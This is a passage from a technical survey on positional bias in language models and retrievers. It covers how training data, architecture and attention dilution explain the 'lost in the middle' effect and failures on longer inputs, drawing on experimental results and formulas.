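| Ordinary | 44.37 | 89.87 | 63.44 |
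| All tokens weighted, own losses | 45.09 | 90.07 | 62.92 |
| Top 20% of tokens, own losses | 46.48 | 90.42 | 60.24 |
| All tokens weighted, frozen copy | 43.89 | 90.34 | 63.08 |
| Top 40% of tokens, frozen copy | 45.09 | 90.37 | 63.73 |

The gains are small, at most 2.1 points on LongBench and 0.6 on RULER, and the version with the largest gains lost 3.2 points on MMLU. For the first 8,000 tokens of a sequence, the short and long contexts are identical, so every difference is zero and the strict version never trains on those tokens. Most MMLU prompts are under 3,000 tokens long, so the model got worse on inputs of a length that its training had skipped, as the data explanation predicts. When the frozen copy was the scorer, early tokens could also get weight, and the strict version scored slightly higher on MMLU than the ordinary loss.

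The same study complicates the advice to balance sources. With the ordinary loss, training on books alone gave a LongBench score of 44.37, compared with 37.43 for Fu and colleagues' mixture. Helm and colleagues found that most packed sequences in that mixture consisted of two unrelated documents, which limited the useful distances to about 16,000 tokens on average.

When Helm and colleagues selected only tokens that the longer context made easier to predict, ignoring those whose loss it raised, such as "inspired", the RULER score fell to 85.26, well below the score with the ordinary loss. According to them, loss drops slightly at later positions anyway, so many of the selected tokens had no real long-range dependency. Selecting only tokens whose probability at least doubled, and filling the rest of the quota at random, brought the score back up to 90.29.

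## Search models trained with the answer at the start, middle or end

Jia and colleagues found that long documents helped most when their distant text was useful for prediction. Researchers can test usefulness more cleanly with search models, because they can choose which part of each training document contains the answer without changing the amount of text at any position.

A dense retriever is a neural network that represents a whole text as a single vector. A search system computes the vectors of all its documents in advance. When it receives a query, it computes the query's vector and ranks the documents by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query's vector and each document's. Some retrievers use the output at a single pooling token, at the start or end of the text, as the text's vector, while others average the outputs at all tokens.

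### How position becomes a shortcut

Retrievers learn from pairs, each consisting of a query and a document that answers it. The other documents in the same training batch usually serve as wrong answers. If *q* is the query, *d*⁺ the right document and *d*ⱼ the wrong ones, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(cos(*q*, *d*⁺)/τ) / (exp(cos(*q*, *d*⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(*q*, *d*ⱼ)/τ)) ],

where τ is a small constant. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right document. Suppose τ is 0.05 and 255 wrong documents all have a similarity of 0.5 to the query. A right document with a similarity of 0.7 then gets a probability of 18%, and one with 0.8 gets 61%. Training therefore pulls each query towards its own document and away from the others.

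If every answer in the training data is in the first third of its document, a vector that describes only that third can achieve as low a loss as one that describes the whole text, and it has more room for the details that matter. The model can then learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. The model still reads text at the later positions in every long document, but those positions never contain the answer, like the early positions in Yudin's experiment. A test with late answers is a covariate shift, because moving the answer does not change which document is right.

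### Early answers in ordinary search data

MS MARCO, a large collection of web queries and documents, is a main source of training data for retrievers. Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, found that its relevant passages start early, at a median of 746 characters into the document. They trained a retriever on this data, then tested it with each relevant passage moved to ten evenly spaced places in its document. The retriever did better when the passage was moved to the start and worse when it was moved anywhere else. Further training on MS MARCO widened the gap. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) also found that several retrievers scored a document lower when the same evidence sentence came later in it.

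The bias matches the data, but something else could still have caused it. The retriever that Coelho and colleagues trained had no noticeable preference for any position until it learned to match pairs of excerpts cut at random from the same document. After that training, and before it had seen any MS MARCO queries, it favoured the beginning, even though the random pairs did not favour any location.

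Coelho and colleagues suggest that the cause is the text itself, because web pages often put their most important content first. A vector that emphasises the opening might then match an excerpt from anywhere in the page fairly well. *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020) only partly supports the premise. Its annotators, who read snippets in random order, found more relevant material early in web documents, but also a sizeable amount later.

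### Four training sets for eight models

*Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?*, by Yu and colleagues, varied the location of the answer directly. They split English Wikipedia articles into thirds and had GPT-4o-mini write a query for each third that could not be answered from the other two. The three queries for an article shared the same imagined reader, difficulty and length, to keep their style similar.

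Three rerankers then checked every query. A reranker reads a query and a text together and scores how well they match. Yu and colleagues kept a query only if all three rerankers scored the intended third at least 0.3 higher than either of the others, which left 481,236 of about 2.9 million queries. A separate language model judged each third on its own and rated 90.4% of the kept queries it checked as answerable only from the intended third. The figure was 51.4% for queries that the rerankers did not match to the intended third.

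Nearly 70% of the remaining queries were about the first third of an article, so the team sampled from them to remove the imbalance. They took 8,189 queries about each third from each of the five bands of article length, the most that the scarcest combination of third and band allowed. The start-only, middle-only and end-only training sets each had 40,945 examples and the same mix of article lengths. A balanced set contained 2,729 queries about each third from each band, 40,935 in total.

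Yu and colleagues fine-tuned eight base models on each set, which produced 32 retrievers. The base models had up to about 1.1 billion parameters and included BERT, GPT-2, ModernBERT, BLOOM, Qwen3 and a TinyLlama without position encoding (NoPE). Together they covered learned absolute position vectors, RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE.

### The preference follows the training data

All eight models did best when answers were in the same position as in their training data. One test, FineWeb-PosQ, has questions about the beginning, middle and end of web passages of 500 to 1,024 words. Its measure, nDCG@10, gives a query 1/log₂(*r* + 1) points if the right document is at rank *r* among the first ten, and zero otherwise, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.63. On questions about the beginning, ModernBERT-large scored 0.778 after training with answers only at the start and 0.475 after training with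 answers only at the end. On questions about the end, it scored 0.447 and 0.743 respectively.

The position sensitivity index summarises such differences as

1 − (lowest score / highest score),

where the scores are averages for different answer locations. For ModernBERT-large after start-only training, this gives 1 − 0.447/0.778 = 0.43. An index of zero means equal performance everywhere, including equally bad performance. The index also tends to rise with the number of locations, because the lowest of twenty noisy averages is usually further from the highest than the lowest of three. Values from tests that divide documents differently are therefore not comparable.

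Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment for two models, using three fresh samples of training data. The table shows the average nDCG@10 for Qwen3-0.6B on SQuAD-PosQ, which groups questions by how many characters come before the answer in the text.

| Training set | Under 100 | 200 to 300 | Over 500 | Mean of all six groups | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start only | 0.688 | 0.574 | 0.399 | 0.549 | 0.420 |
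| Middle only | 0.549 | 0.717 | 0.514 | 0.628 | 0.282 |
| End only | 0.402 | 0.497 | 0.704 | 0.547 | 0.429 |
| Balanced | 0.615 | 0.659 | 0.630 | 0.648 | 0.088 |

This is stronger evidence than the correlation in MS MARCO because each comparison changed where the answers were while keeping the base model, number of examples and mix of document lengths the same. A built-in preference for openings could explain the first row of the table but not the third.

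Balanced training reduced the sensitivity index by 56% to 87% across the tests that control answer location. These percentages compare the balanced retriever with the most sensitive of the three skewed ones, and no developer would deliberately train a retriever that way. Two widely used retrievers, gte-multilingual-base and bge-m3, give a more realistic baseline. In *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026) measured their indices on FineWeb-PosQ at 0.171 and 0.190. The three balanced retrievers that Yu and colleagues tested on FineWeb-PosQ scored between 0.108 and 0.116. The improvement over ordinary practice is therefore closer to a third, although this comparison is rough because the base models and training data differ.

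When the test covered all locations, the balanced retriever's average performance was the best or close to it. On SQuAD-PosQ, it had the highest mean score for five of the eight base models and was within 0.007 of the best for the other three. It was also the best for all three base models tested on FineWeb-PosQ.

However, on three standard tests that do not control the answer's location, the start-only retrievers averaged 0.393 and the balanced ones 0.345. Most of the gap came from FEVER, a fact-checking test whose evidence is usually near the start of documents. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the balanced retrievers did better. A benchmark with the same imbalance as the training data can therefore give higher scores to retrievers that rely on that imbalance.

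### Position, content and architecture

The opening of an article differs from its ending in content as well as position, so a retriever trained only with answers at the start could have learned to favour introductory content. To test this, Yu and colleagues moved the same evidence to the beginning, middle or end of held-out documents, without changing the query or the other text. After start-only training, position accounted for 83% of the variation in average scores for ModernBERT-base, and the passage's original role accounted for 17%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the shares were 67% and 28%, so content had some effect. After balanced training, moving the evidence changed either model's average score by less than one point.

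The shortcut also depends on some information about position. When the team removed BERT's position vectors before fine-tuning, the model could still retrieve documents, but start-only and end-only training no longer produced opposite preferences. TinyLlama, which has no position encoding but processes text from left to right, did learn the preferences.

Fine-tuning set the direction of the bias in search results, but architecture and pretraining still had some influence. Before fine-tuning, the document vectors of most models represented all parts of a text about equally well, though some had a spike at the last segment. When Yu and colleagues moved evidence through MS MARCO documents and measured its effect on query similarity, five of the eight models closely followed the bias in their training sets. GPT-2 gave the highest similarity to evidence at the very end, whichever of the three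 skewed sets it was trained on. BERT's similarity peaked just past the middle after training with answers only at the end.

The main competing explanation is uneven attention. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) calls a retriever fair if its document vector represents a passage equally well wherever the passage is. According to Michail and colleagues, that study traced unfairness to the pooling token, which attends mostly to early tokens. They tested a partial correction that needs no retraining. It spreads the pooling token's attention more evenly over the document while the system computes the vector. One moderate setting lowered the sensitivity index of gte-multilingual-base on FineWeb-PosQ from 0.171 to 0.118. Late-evidence scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 72.2 to 75.6, while early-evidence scores fell from 87.2 to 85.7.

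The training data could explain this result, because training sets the weights that determine attention. Yu and colleagues also trained ModernBERT-base with four ways of producing the document vector, including averaging over all tokens, and each time the model favoured the part of the document where the answers had been in training. A retriever may carry out the shortcut through uneven attention, but neither study shows how much of the unevenness in commercial or public retrievers comes from their training data.

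### Applying the result to models that generate text

This experiment provides only limited evidence about why text-generating models also show position bias. All its base models were small. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found position bias in larger retrievers too, across ten models with up to 12 billion parameters. The average sensitivity index rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those near 2,048, and had no clear relation to model size. But within the Qwen3 family, the index for the longest documents fell from 0.49 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.34 at 8 billion. Nobody has repeated the controlled placement experiment with models that large, so they might be less likely to learn the shortcut.

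The training queries were also synthetic. Qwen3 retrievers trained on them showed the same preferences on 66,639 human-written Korean questions, so the bias probably does not depend on GPT-4o-mini's style. Training on human queries could still produce a weaker effect, since real data rarely puts every answer in the same third.

Retrievers and text generators differ more basically in their training objective. A retriever has to fit a document into one vector before the query is available, so details from the beginning compete with details from the end. A text generator keeps a separate vector for every token and can refer back to them when it processes the question. It also learns from predictions at every position, whereas a contrastive loss scores whole documents. When Coelho and colleagues trained their model to fill in missing words, it was about equally accurate in all parts of the text.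 The preference for the beginning appeared only with contrastive training.

Models can also learn such a shortcut without a contrastive loss. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT to mark the start and end of the answer to a question in a passage, using only questions whose answer was in the first sentence. The model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, was 37.48, compared with 85.06 for a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The model trained on first-sentence answers scored only 12.12 on questions whose answer came after the first sentence.

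Ko and colleagues then cut off every fine-tuning passage after its first sentence. The model's score on the ordinary test rose to 81.18, so it did better without the later text, which had never contained an answer. BERT had already learned to process later positions in pretraining, so fine-tuning did not have to cover them.

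## Why information in the middle of a long input gets lost

Many models that generate text also have a position bias. They answer a question best when the relevant passage is near the start or end of the input and worst when it is in the middle, so a plot of accuracy against the passage's position is U-shaped. Liu, Lin and colleagues reported this in 2023 and named it "lost in the middle". They gave models including GPT-3.5 and Claude a question with a set of documents, and varied the position of the document that contained the answer.

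Wang, Xiong and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 documents in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025). Mistral 7B answered 72.5% of the questions correctly when the right document came first, 60.7% when it came tenth and 64.9% when it came last. Researchers call the advantage of early passages primacy and that of late passages recency. The terms come from psychology, where they describe how people who memorise a list recall its two ends best.

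A shortage of long distances in the training data can't produce a U-shaped curve by itself. It would make the first document the hardest to use, because that document is farthest from the question, but for Mistral the first document was the easiest.

### How the curve changes as the window fills up

Early studies disagreed about whether the U exists. Those that found it mostly used inputs of up to 6,000 tokens, while one with inputs of about 100,000 tokens did not find it. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the U depends on how much of the context window the input fills.

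One study tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each test put a short relevant text at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text, and the input filled between 6% and 100% of the window. The study measured the depth of the U-shaped performance curve by adding two gaps, start minus middle and end minus middle, and set the depth to zero unless both gaps were positive.

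The U-shaped accuracy curve was strongest in inputs that filled at most half the context window. In longer inputs, accuracy for texts at the start fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for texts at the end held up. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on texts at the end, which were closest to the question, worse on those in the middle and worst on those at the start.

For each question that required combining facts, the team also asked a simpler one that only required finding a fact. When a model got the simpler question right, its accuracy on the harder one depended much less on position. Most of the position bias therefore came from models failing to find the text rather than reasoning badly about it.

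Veseli and colleagues suggest that the U-shaped pattern may be clearer in shorter inputs because models train more on short sequences, but they did not test this. Their idea would fit the explanation based on rare distances.

### The curve in 2026 models

Tests of newer models have had mixed results. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from Chinese developers by placing a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of filler, with 50 problems per condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four newest models. The filler consisted of other problems, with worked solutions in the first two columns of results and without solutions in the last three.

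| Model | Solved, 64,000 tokens: end | Solved, 64,000 tokens: middle | Unsolved, 8,000 tokens: end | Unsolved, 8,000 tokens: middle | Unsolved, 8,000 tokens: middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 100 | 44 | 100 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 78 | 98 |

Three of the four models had almost no trouble with problems in the middle when the other problems came with solutions. All four did much worse there when the other problems had no solutions, but this doesn't measure lost information alone, because a model that reads dozens of unanswered problems also has to work out which one to solve. Across the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers for problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the other problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. Zhang and colleagues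 acknowledge that their evidence can't fully separate this confusion from an effect of position.

Using unrelated prose as filler removes most of the confusion. With this filler, three of the five older models stayed within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end, at every length, although the small Qwen 2.5 7B still lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens. The study never placed the problem at the start, so its results can't show whether accuracy is U-shaped across positions or simply rises towards the end.

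*StepBench* (2026) asked models to find errors in step-by-step procedures. Gemini 3 Flash detected an incorrect step more often when it was last (77.0%) than when it was first (64.9%). It did best on missing steps when the gap was in the middle (81.5%), compared with 77.0% for the first step and 74.8% for the last. The missing-step results are the reverse of a U-shaped curve, but the procedures differed between positions, so position may not be the cause.

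The bias may also matter less in practice than in these tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research that found the bias to be marginal in practical search-and-answer systems, where it also affects distracting passages.

There is little evidence about the largest context windows. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that the report on Kimi K3, a newer model with a million-token window, gives benchmark scores but no measurements of how the model spreads its attention over the input.

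### List recall and the data explanation

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, propose that the U comes from what models have to retrieve during training. Some predictions need information from anywhere in the text, and others need only the last few words. To test this, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama 3.2 1B from random weights on lists of 64 nouns, using three tasks:

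- in free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order
- in running span, it had to output the last *n* nouns, with *n* between 1 and 7
- in the combined task, it had to do both.

The nouns were random and every list had the same length, so every position in the list got the same amount and kind of text. The positions differed only in how often the task required recalling them. If the values of *n* are equally likely, every running-span trial requires recall of the last noun, one in seven requires recall of the seventh from the end, and none requires recall of any of the first 57. Models trained on this task showed recency, as expected.

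With free recall, the models recalled nearly every noun, so accuracy could hardly vary with a noun's position in the list. They showed primacy in the order of their answers, which tended to start with the first noun and move forward through the list. With the combined task, both GPT-2 models had a U-shaped accuracy curve.

Llama 3.2 1B was an exception. It preferred to begin its answers from either end of the list, but stayed almost perfect on the combined task. In a second experiment, the models had to fill in blanks in a repeated part of a sequence of symbols. When some blanks came from anywhere and others from near the end, GPT-2 again showed a clear U-shaped curve, while Llama's was much shallower. A preference for the ends may therefore reduce accuracy only when the task is hard for the model.

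The training data explain recency in these experiments but not primacy, because free recall requires the first noun no more often than the thirtieth. To find what else causes primacy, Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which processes the list one item at a time, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder lets every item attend to items on both sides, recalled items from all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start its recall at any position. The researchers conclude that primacy requires both left-to-right processing and a task that involves recalling the whole list.

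They also tested attention sinks, which are early tokens, usually the first, that draw a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. They applied dropout to whole attention layers that contained sinks. In free recall, accuracy fell throughout the list, most of all for the first noun. In the combined task, both GPT-2 models no longer showed a U-shaped accuracy curve, while Llama's accuracy fell only near the start. Accuracy on the running span task hardly changed. Disrupting a whole layer does more than remove a sink, but when they disrupted attention to other positions, accuracy fell only near those positions.

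Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about a million parameters each and found that attention sinks and position bias changed independently. Changing the training objective while keeping the architecture the same removed almost all of the sink. This makes it less likely that sinks are a general cause of primacy, though models this small may behave differently from large ones.

### A U shape before any training

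The competing explanation is that a transformer favours the ends of its input before it has learned anything. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives this for models with random weights. Their queries and keys are unrelated, so all attention scores are about equal, and the token at position *m* gives a weight of about 1/*m* to each token from 1 to *m*.

With one layer there is no bias, because the last of *n* tokens gives every token the same weight, 1/*n*. With two layers, token *j* can also reach the last token through other tokens. The first layer passes a share 1/*m* of token *j* to each token *m* from *j* onwards, and the second passes a share 1/*n* of token *m* to the last token. Adding up these routes gives the influence of token *j* on the last token:

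(1/*n*) Σ 1/*m*, with *m* running from *j* to *n*.

For *n* = 100, the first token has 100 routes and the last has one. Influence falls from about 0.052 for the first token to 0.007 for the fiftieth and 0.0001 for the last, which is primacy without recency.

Residual connections produce the other end of the curve. They add each layer's input to its output, so every token keeps a direct copy of itself. If each layer's output is half copy and half attention, then after two layers a quarter of the last token's output is a pure copy, half has gone through attention once, and a quarter has gone through it twice.

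| Token | Attention only | Half copy, half attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0519 | 0.0180 |
| 10 | 0.0236 | 0.0109 |
| 50 | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| 99 | 0.0002 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.2550 |

This curve is U-shaped only in a narrow sense, because influence falls until token 99 and then jumps at token 100, the last token. Chowdhury's formula has the same shape at any depth. In a typical prompt, the last token belongs to the question, so the jump can't explain why a model makes good use of a document just before the question. Chowdhury reports that training spreads the jump over the last 10% to 15% of tokens, so that part of recency is learned.

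More layers make the bias towards the start more extreme. For long inputs without residual connections, the influence at relative position *x* = *j*/*n* after *H* layers, compared with an even spread, is

(ln(1/*x*))^(*H*−1) / (*H*−1)!.

In theory, the influence of the middle of the input on the last token's output is 0.69 for two layers and less than 10⁻²⁵ for 24. Residual connections let information skip layers, which makes the real difference between positions far smaller. Chowdhury measured this difference in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers, by calculating how strongly a small change at each of 2,048 positions affects the last token's output. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest. The rank correlation between the measurements and the theory was 0.99, and removing RoPE made almost no difference.

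After pretraining, the ratio was about 1,000. Chowdhury takes this as a sign that ordinary training doesn't overcome the initial bias. But the bias grew tenfold, so training may also have added to it, as the data explanation would predict. He doesn't claim that this measure of influence equals accuracy at finding information.

### Two other theories of the architecture

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) described similar effects in trained models. In this theory, the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, shifts influence towards the start of the input. Residual connections and any position encoding that favours nearby tokens shift it towards the end.

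Chowdhury finds that RoPE has no effect, but the two results are compatible because RoPE does not favour nearby tokens while the weights are random and can come to favour them during training. ALiBi penalises distant tokens from the start of training, so Chowdhury's equal attention weights would not describe an untrained ALiBi model.

The team tested the theory on ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They first measured how strongly each layer mixes attention with the direct copy, then predicted each position's influence. They measured error as the average distance influence would have to move along the input to turn the predicted curve into the measured one, as a share of the input's length. The error averaged 0.09, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual connections. When they strengthened or weakened attention in six models, the theory predicted the direction of the change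 in all 24 comparisons.

Chowdhury objects that a theory using measurements from trained models can't fully separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. Herasimchyk and colleagues also leave the link between influence and task accuracy to future work.

In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) narrow the claim further with a third theory, which treats a transformer's layers as steps of a continuous process and tracks each position's influence during training. They state that they have not proved that causal masking and residual connections always produce a U-shaped pattern. Early tokens have more routes to the output, but the contributions of those routes can cancel out. Residual connections preserve an emphasis on the end but do not create it. The emphasis has to come from the task, for example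 when the answer depends on the last token. The U shape appears only if the influence of both ends exceeds that of the middle by enough to outweigh this cancellation. Huan and Yuan give conditions that guarantee this, but leave open whether real models meet them.

### What each explanation predicts about training

If demand in the training data determines the curve, a model trained mostly on questions about the middle should do best there. Most of the search models in the previous section behaved this way, though they had a different training objective.

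Chowdhury's architectural explanation predicts that a model learns to use the middle of an input more slowly, because the training signal for using a middle token shrinks by the same factor as that token's influence. Training equally on all positions would then still leave a U-shaped performance curve, and the model would need extra training on the middle to flatten it. Chowdhury does not claim that the bias is insurmountable, and he names training aimed at particular positions as an open question, so a flat curve after such training would not refute his explanation.

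The two explanations differ most clearly over what happens when a model gets equal practice at retrieving information from every position. Free recall provides that practice, and the models still began recalling from the start of the list, which supports a role for architecture. But their accuracy was almost flat across positions, so the architectural handicap reduced it very little by the end of training. Salvatore and colleagues did not train any model on a task that mostly requires information from the middle, which would show directly whether the position of the needed information in training can override the architecture.

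In the long-input formula, influence depends only on relative position, so the curve should look the same whether the input fills a tenth of the window or all of it. Veseli and colleagues found that the curve changes, with primacy fading once the input fills more than half the window. Architecture alone doesn't explain this change, but a shortage of long training sequences might.

In a simplified network with 48 positions, Huan and Yuan increased the weight of the loss at positions with too little influence, but this reduced the imbalance by only about 8%. Only 15% of the training signal was adjustable, and the rest came from the last token. The network's attention weights were also fixed, so it could not learn to shift attention to other positions as a real transformer can.

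### Training models to use every position

Several groups have tried to make accuracy more even across positions by fine-tuning models on questions about all parts of a long input. An, Ma and colleagues did this in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), using synthetic data designed to teach a model to notice details throughout its context. Wang and colleagues consider such training effective but think it requires a lot of data and computation.

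The researchers' own method, Pos2Distill, uses the model's answers from its best position to train it on the others. The model first answers a question with the right document placed first. The researchers then move the document elsewhere and train the model to give each token of that answer the same probability as before. They chose this target because errors often began with a single wrong token. When they corrected that token by hand, the model could finish the answer correctly, so it had not lost the information altogether.

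The table shows how accurately Qwen1.5 7B answers questions with 20 documents, by the position of the correct document. All the trained versions used the same mix of training data.

| Training | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 60.9 |
| Imitating the text of the best answer | 61.7 | 58.7 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 61.9 |
| Matching its token probabilities | 61.7 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 66.4 | 67.6 |
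| Full Pos2Distill | 69.9 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 |

Training the model to imitate the text flattened the accuracy curve mostly by lowering accuracy at the first position. Training it to match probabilities raised accuracy at the other positions, but the first position became the worst. The full method also gives extra weight to positions where the model's probabilities are furthest from the target, and adds a term that protects accuracy at the first position. These methods produced different curves from the same training data, so where answers appear in training does not alone determine the curve.

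The improvement carried over to longer inputs. Mistral 7B was trained with 20 documents, but the gap between its best and worst positions with 50 documents fell from 17.8 points to 3.0. In Qwen2.5 32B, a larger model with a shallower curve to begin with, the gap fell from 7.0 to 3.8. Changing the position encoding without training helped less. With Ms-PoE, a method that rescales the encoding, Llama 3 8B still scored 65.7 at the first position, 57.3 at the tenth and 62.5 at the last.

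Fine-tuning on only 250 examples raised Mistral's average from 64.8% to 70.2%. This counts against a strong form of the architectural explanation, in which models are very hard to train to use the middle of an input. Mistral may already have learned to use the middle during pretraining, and fine-tuning may only have made it do so more reliably. After fine-tuning, the model's attention followed the relevant document as it moved. As with counting from the end of a list, improvement through training does not establish what caused the weakness.

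For questions that require two documents, Wang and colleagues used the last two places, instead of the first, as the model's best position. They trained the model to reproduce its reasoning from that position when the documents were elsewhere. In Qwen2.5 7B, the gap between the best and worst arrangements fell from 11.6 points to 4.8. After training, accuracy was still slightly higher when the two documents were next to each other than when other text separated them.

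## Attention outputs that change as the input grows

Attention outputs are averages over tokens, and an average over 10,000 tokens behaves differently from one over 100. A longer input therefore changes the activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next), wherever the relevant text is. Later layers may then receive activations unlike any they received in training, even if every token and position is familiar.

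### How the weight on one token shrinks

Suppose the last of *L* tokens has to attend to one target token. Let *s*\* be the target's score and *s*ⱼ the score of another token *j*. Softmax gives the target the weight

e^(*s*\*) / (e^(*s*\*) + Σ e^(*s*ⱼ)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(*s*\*) turns this into

1 / (1 + (*L* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average of e^(*s*ⱼ − *s*\*) over the other *L* − 1 tokens, in other words their average weight relative to the target's. With *r* = 0.01, the target's weight is about 0.50 at *L* = 100, 0.09 at *L* = 1,000 and 0.01 at *L* = 10,000. This is attention dilution. In the one-layer copying models of *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, the weight on the correct token fell roughly as this formula predicts for a constant *r*.

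The formula is exact, but *r* depends on the text. If a target token has a weight close to 1, adding a thousand tokens that each have a ten-thousandth of its weight lowers it only to 0.91, while adding a single token with the same score as the target halves it.

To keep the target's weight constant, *r* has to fall roughly in proportion to 1/*L*. If every other token's score is lower than the target's by the same gap *g*, then *r* = e^(−*g*), and *g* must grow by ln 10 (about 2.3) for every tenfold increase in length. Short training inputs require smaller gaps. *SharpDraft* (2026) cites a result from LM-Infinite, an earlier method, that if the scores stay within fixed limits, attention over a longer input can be spread more evenly than it ever was in training.

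### Averages that vary less

Let *v*₁ to *v*ₙ be independent values, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum is *n*σ², because independent values have no covariance. Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², so the variance of the average is

*n*σ² / *n*² = σ²/*n*.

The standard deviation therefore falls as 1/√*n*. Going from 16 values to 16,384 makes it 32 times smaller. With fixed weights *a*ᵢ, the variance is σ² Σ *a*ᵢ², which is σ²/*n* if the weights are equal but close to σ² if one token gets nearly all the weight. Attention output varies less on longer inputs only to the extent that the weights spread across more tokens.

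In *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) prove that the variance of each component of a softmax attention output tends to zero as the input grows. They assume independent tokens from a finite vocabulary, a fixed query, and value vectors that average to zero.

Real text breaks these assumptions, so the researchers measured one component of the first layer's attention output in Llama 3.2 1B, over 100 sequences at each length. For random tokens without position encoding, its standard deviation fell roughly as *N*^(−0.5) with input length *N*, as the theory predicts. It also fell clearly for random tokens with position encoding and for ordinary sentences.

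Llama's training data included sentences of this kind and length, so its later layers had already trained on outputs with less variation. The measurement does not show that the decline in variation harms Llama's accuracy. The decline becomes a shift only at lengths beyond those in training.

The researchers trained one-layer models on inputs of up to 16 items and tested them on inputs of up to 16,384. In one task, the models had to report the item with the highest value, and in the other, they had to find the entry that matched a given key. The order of the items doesn't matter in either task, so position encoding can't be the cause of a failure. Some models applied layer normalisation right after attention. This subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The researchers also tried sharpening the softmax at test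 time. The table shows accuracy averaged over 100 training runs.

| Task | Version | 16 items | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | Plain | 99.6 | 93.7 | 78.0 | 44.2 | 20.8 |
| | Normalised | 99.6 | 94.8 | 81.0 | 49.2 | 22.6 |
| | Sharpened | 99.6 | 94.1 | 81.2 | 54.2 | 27.1 |
| | Both | 99.7 | 95.1 | 84.0 | 58.9 | 30.4 |
| Matching entry | Plain | 99.3 | 89.5 | 67.6 | 38.7 | 17.8 |
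| | Normalised | 99.4 | 90.7 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 22.4 |
| | Sharpened | 99.3 | 89.3 | 67.8 | 38.6 | 20.8 |
| | Both | 99.4 | 90.6 | 71.7 | 44.5 | 27.7 |

Normalisation gave a consistent but small improvement. On the highest-value task, accuracy fell by 55 points between 16 and 4,096 items, and normalisation recovered 5 of them. This is plausibly because normalisation restores the overall size of the output but not the target's share of it, which dilution has reduced. If the target contributes 1% of the average, rescaling enlarges the other 99% as well. The shift in size therefore seems to cause only a small part of the failure.

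### A task where the direction survives

Normalisation works better when a longer input weakens the signal for the right answer but doesn't obscure it. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) study such a task, in which the model reads a list of distinct tokens and must give equal probability to every vocabulary token not on the list. Similarly, a game player must know which squares are still free.

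The simplest model uses uniform attention. Each listed token lowers its own output score, but averaging divides that effect by the length of the list. If every absent token scores more than *C* above every listed one on lists of one and two tokens, and a further balance condition holds, the guaranteed margin on a list of *s* tokens is 2*C*/*s*. With *C* = 5, an absent token is guaranteed to be at least 148 times as likely as a listed one on a list of two tokens, but only 1.6 times as likely on a list of 20. Absent tokens still rank above listed ones at every length, so scaling up the output is enough to sharpen the answer.

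With a vocabulary of nine tokens, models using any scheme that normalised after attention could handle longer lists once they had trained on lists of three. Models that normalised both before and after attention could do so reliably once they had trained on lists of two. On other tasks, normalising after attention helped models find the highest of a set of values, especially on longer inputs, and continue sequences of nested brackets. It helped with one of two simpler formal languages and made little difference to the other.

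### Sharpening attention as the input grows

Another remedy is to multiply every attention score by a factor β before the softmax. This turns a gap of *g* between two scores into β*g*, so increasing β can widen the gaps as much as longer inputs require. If all competitors trail the target by the same gap, β has to grow as log *n* for an input of *n* tokens. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* that log *n* is the critical rate in a simplified model. All tokens collapse towards a single direction if β grows more slowly than this, and each token attends only to itself if β grows faster.

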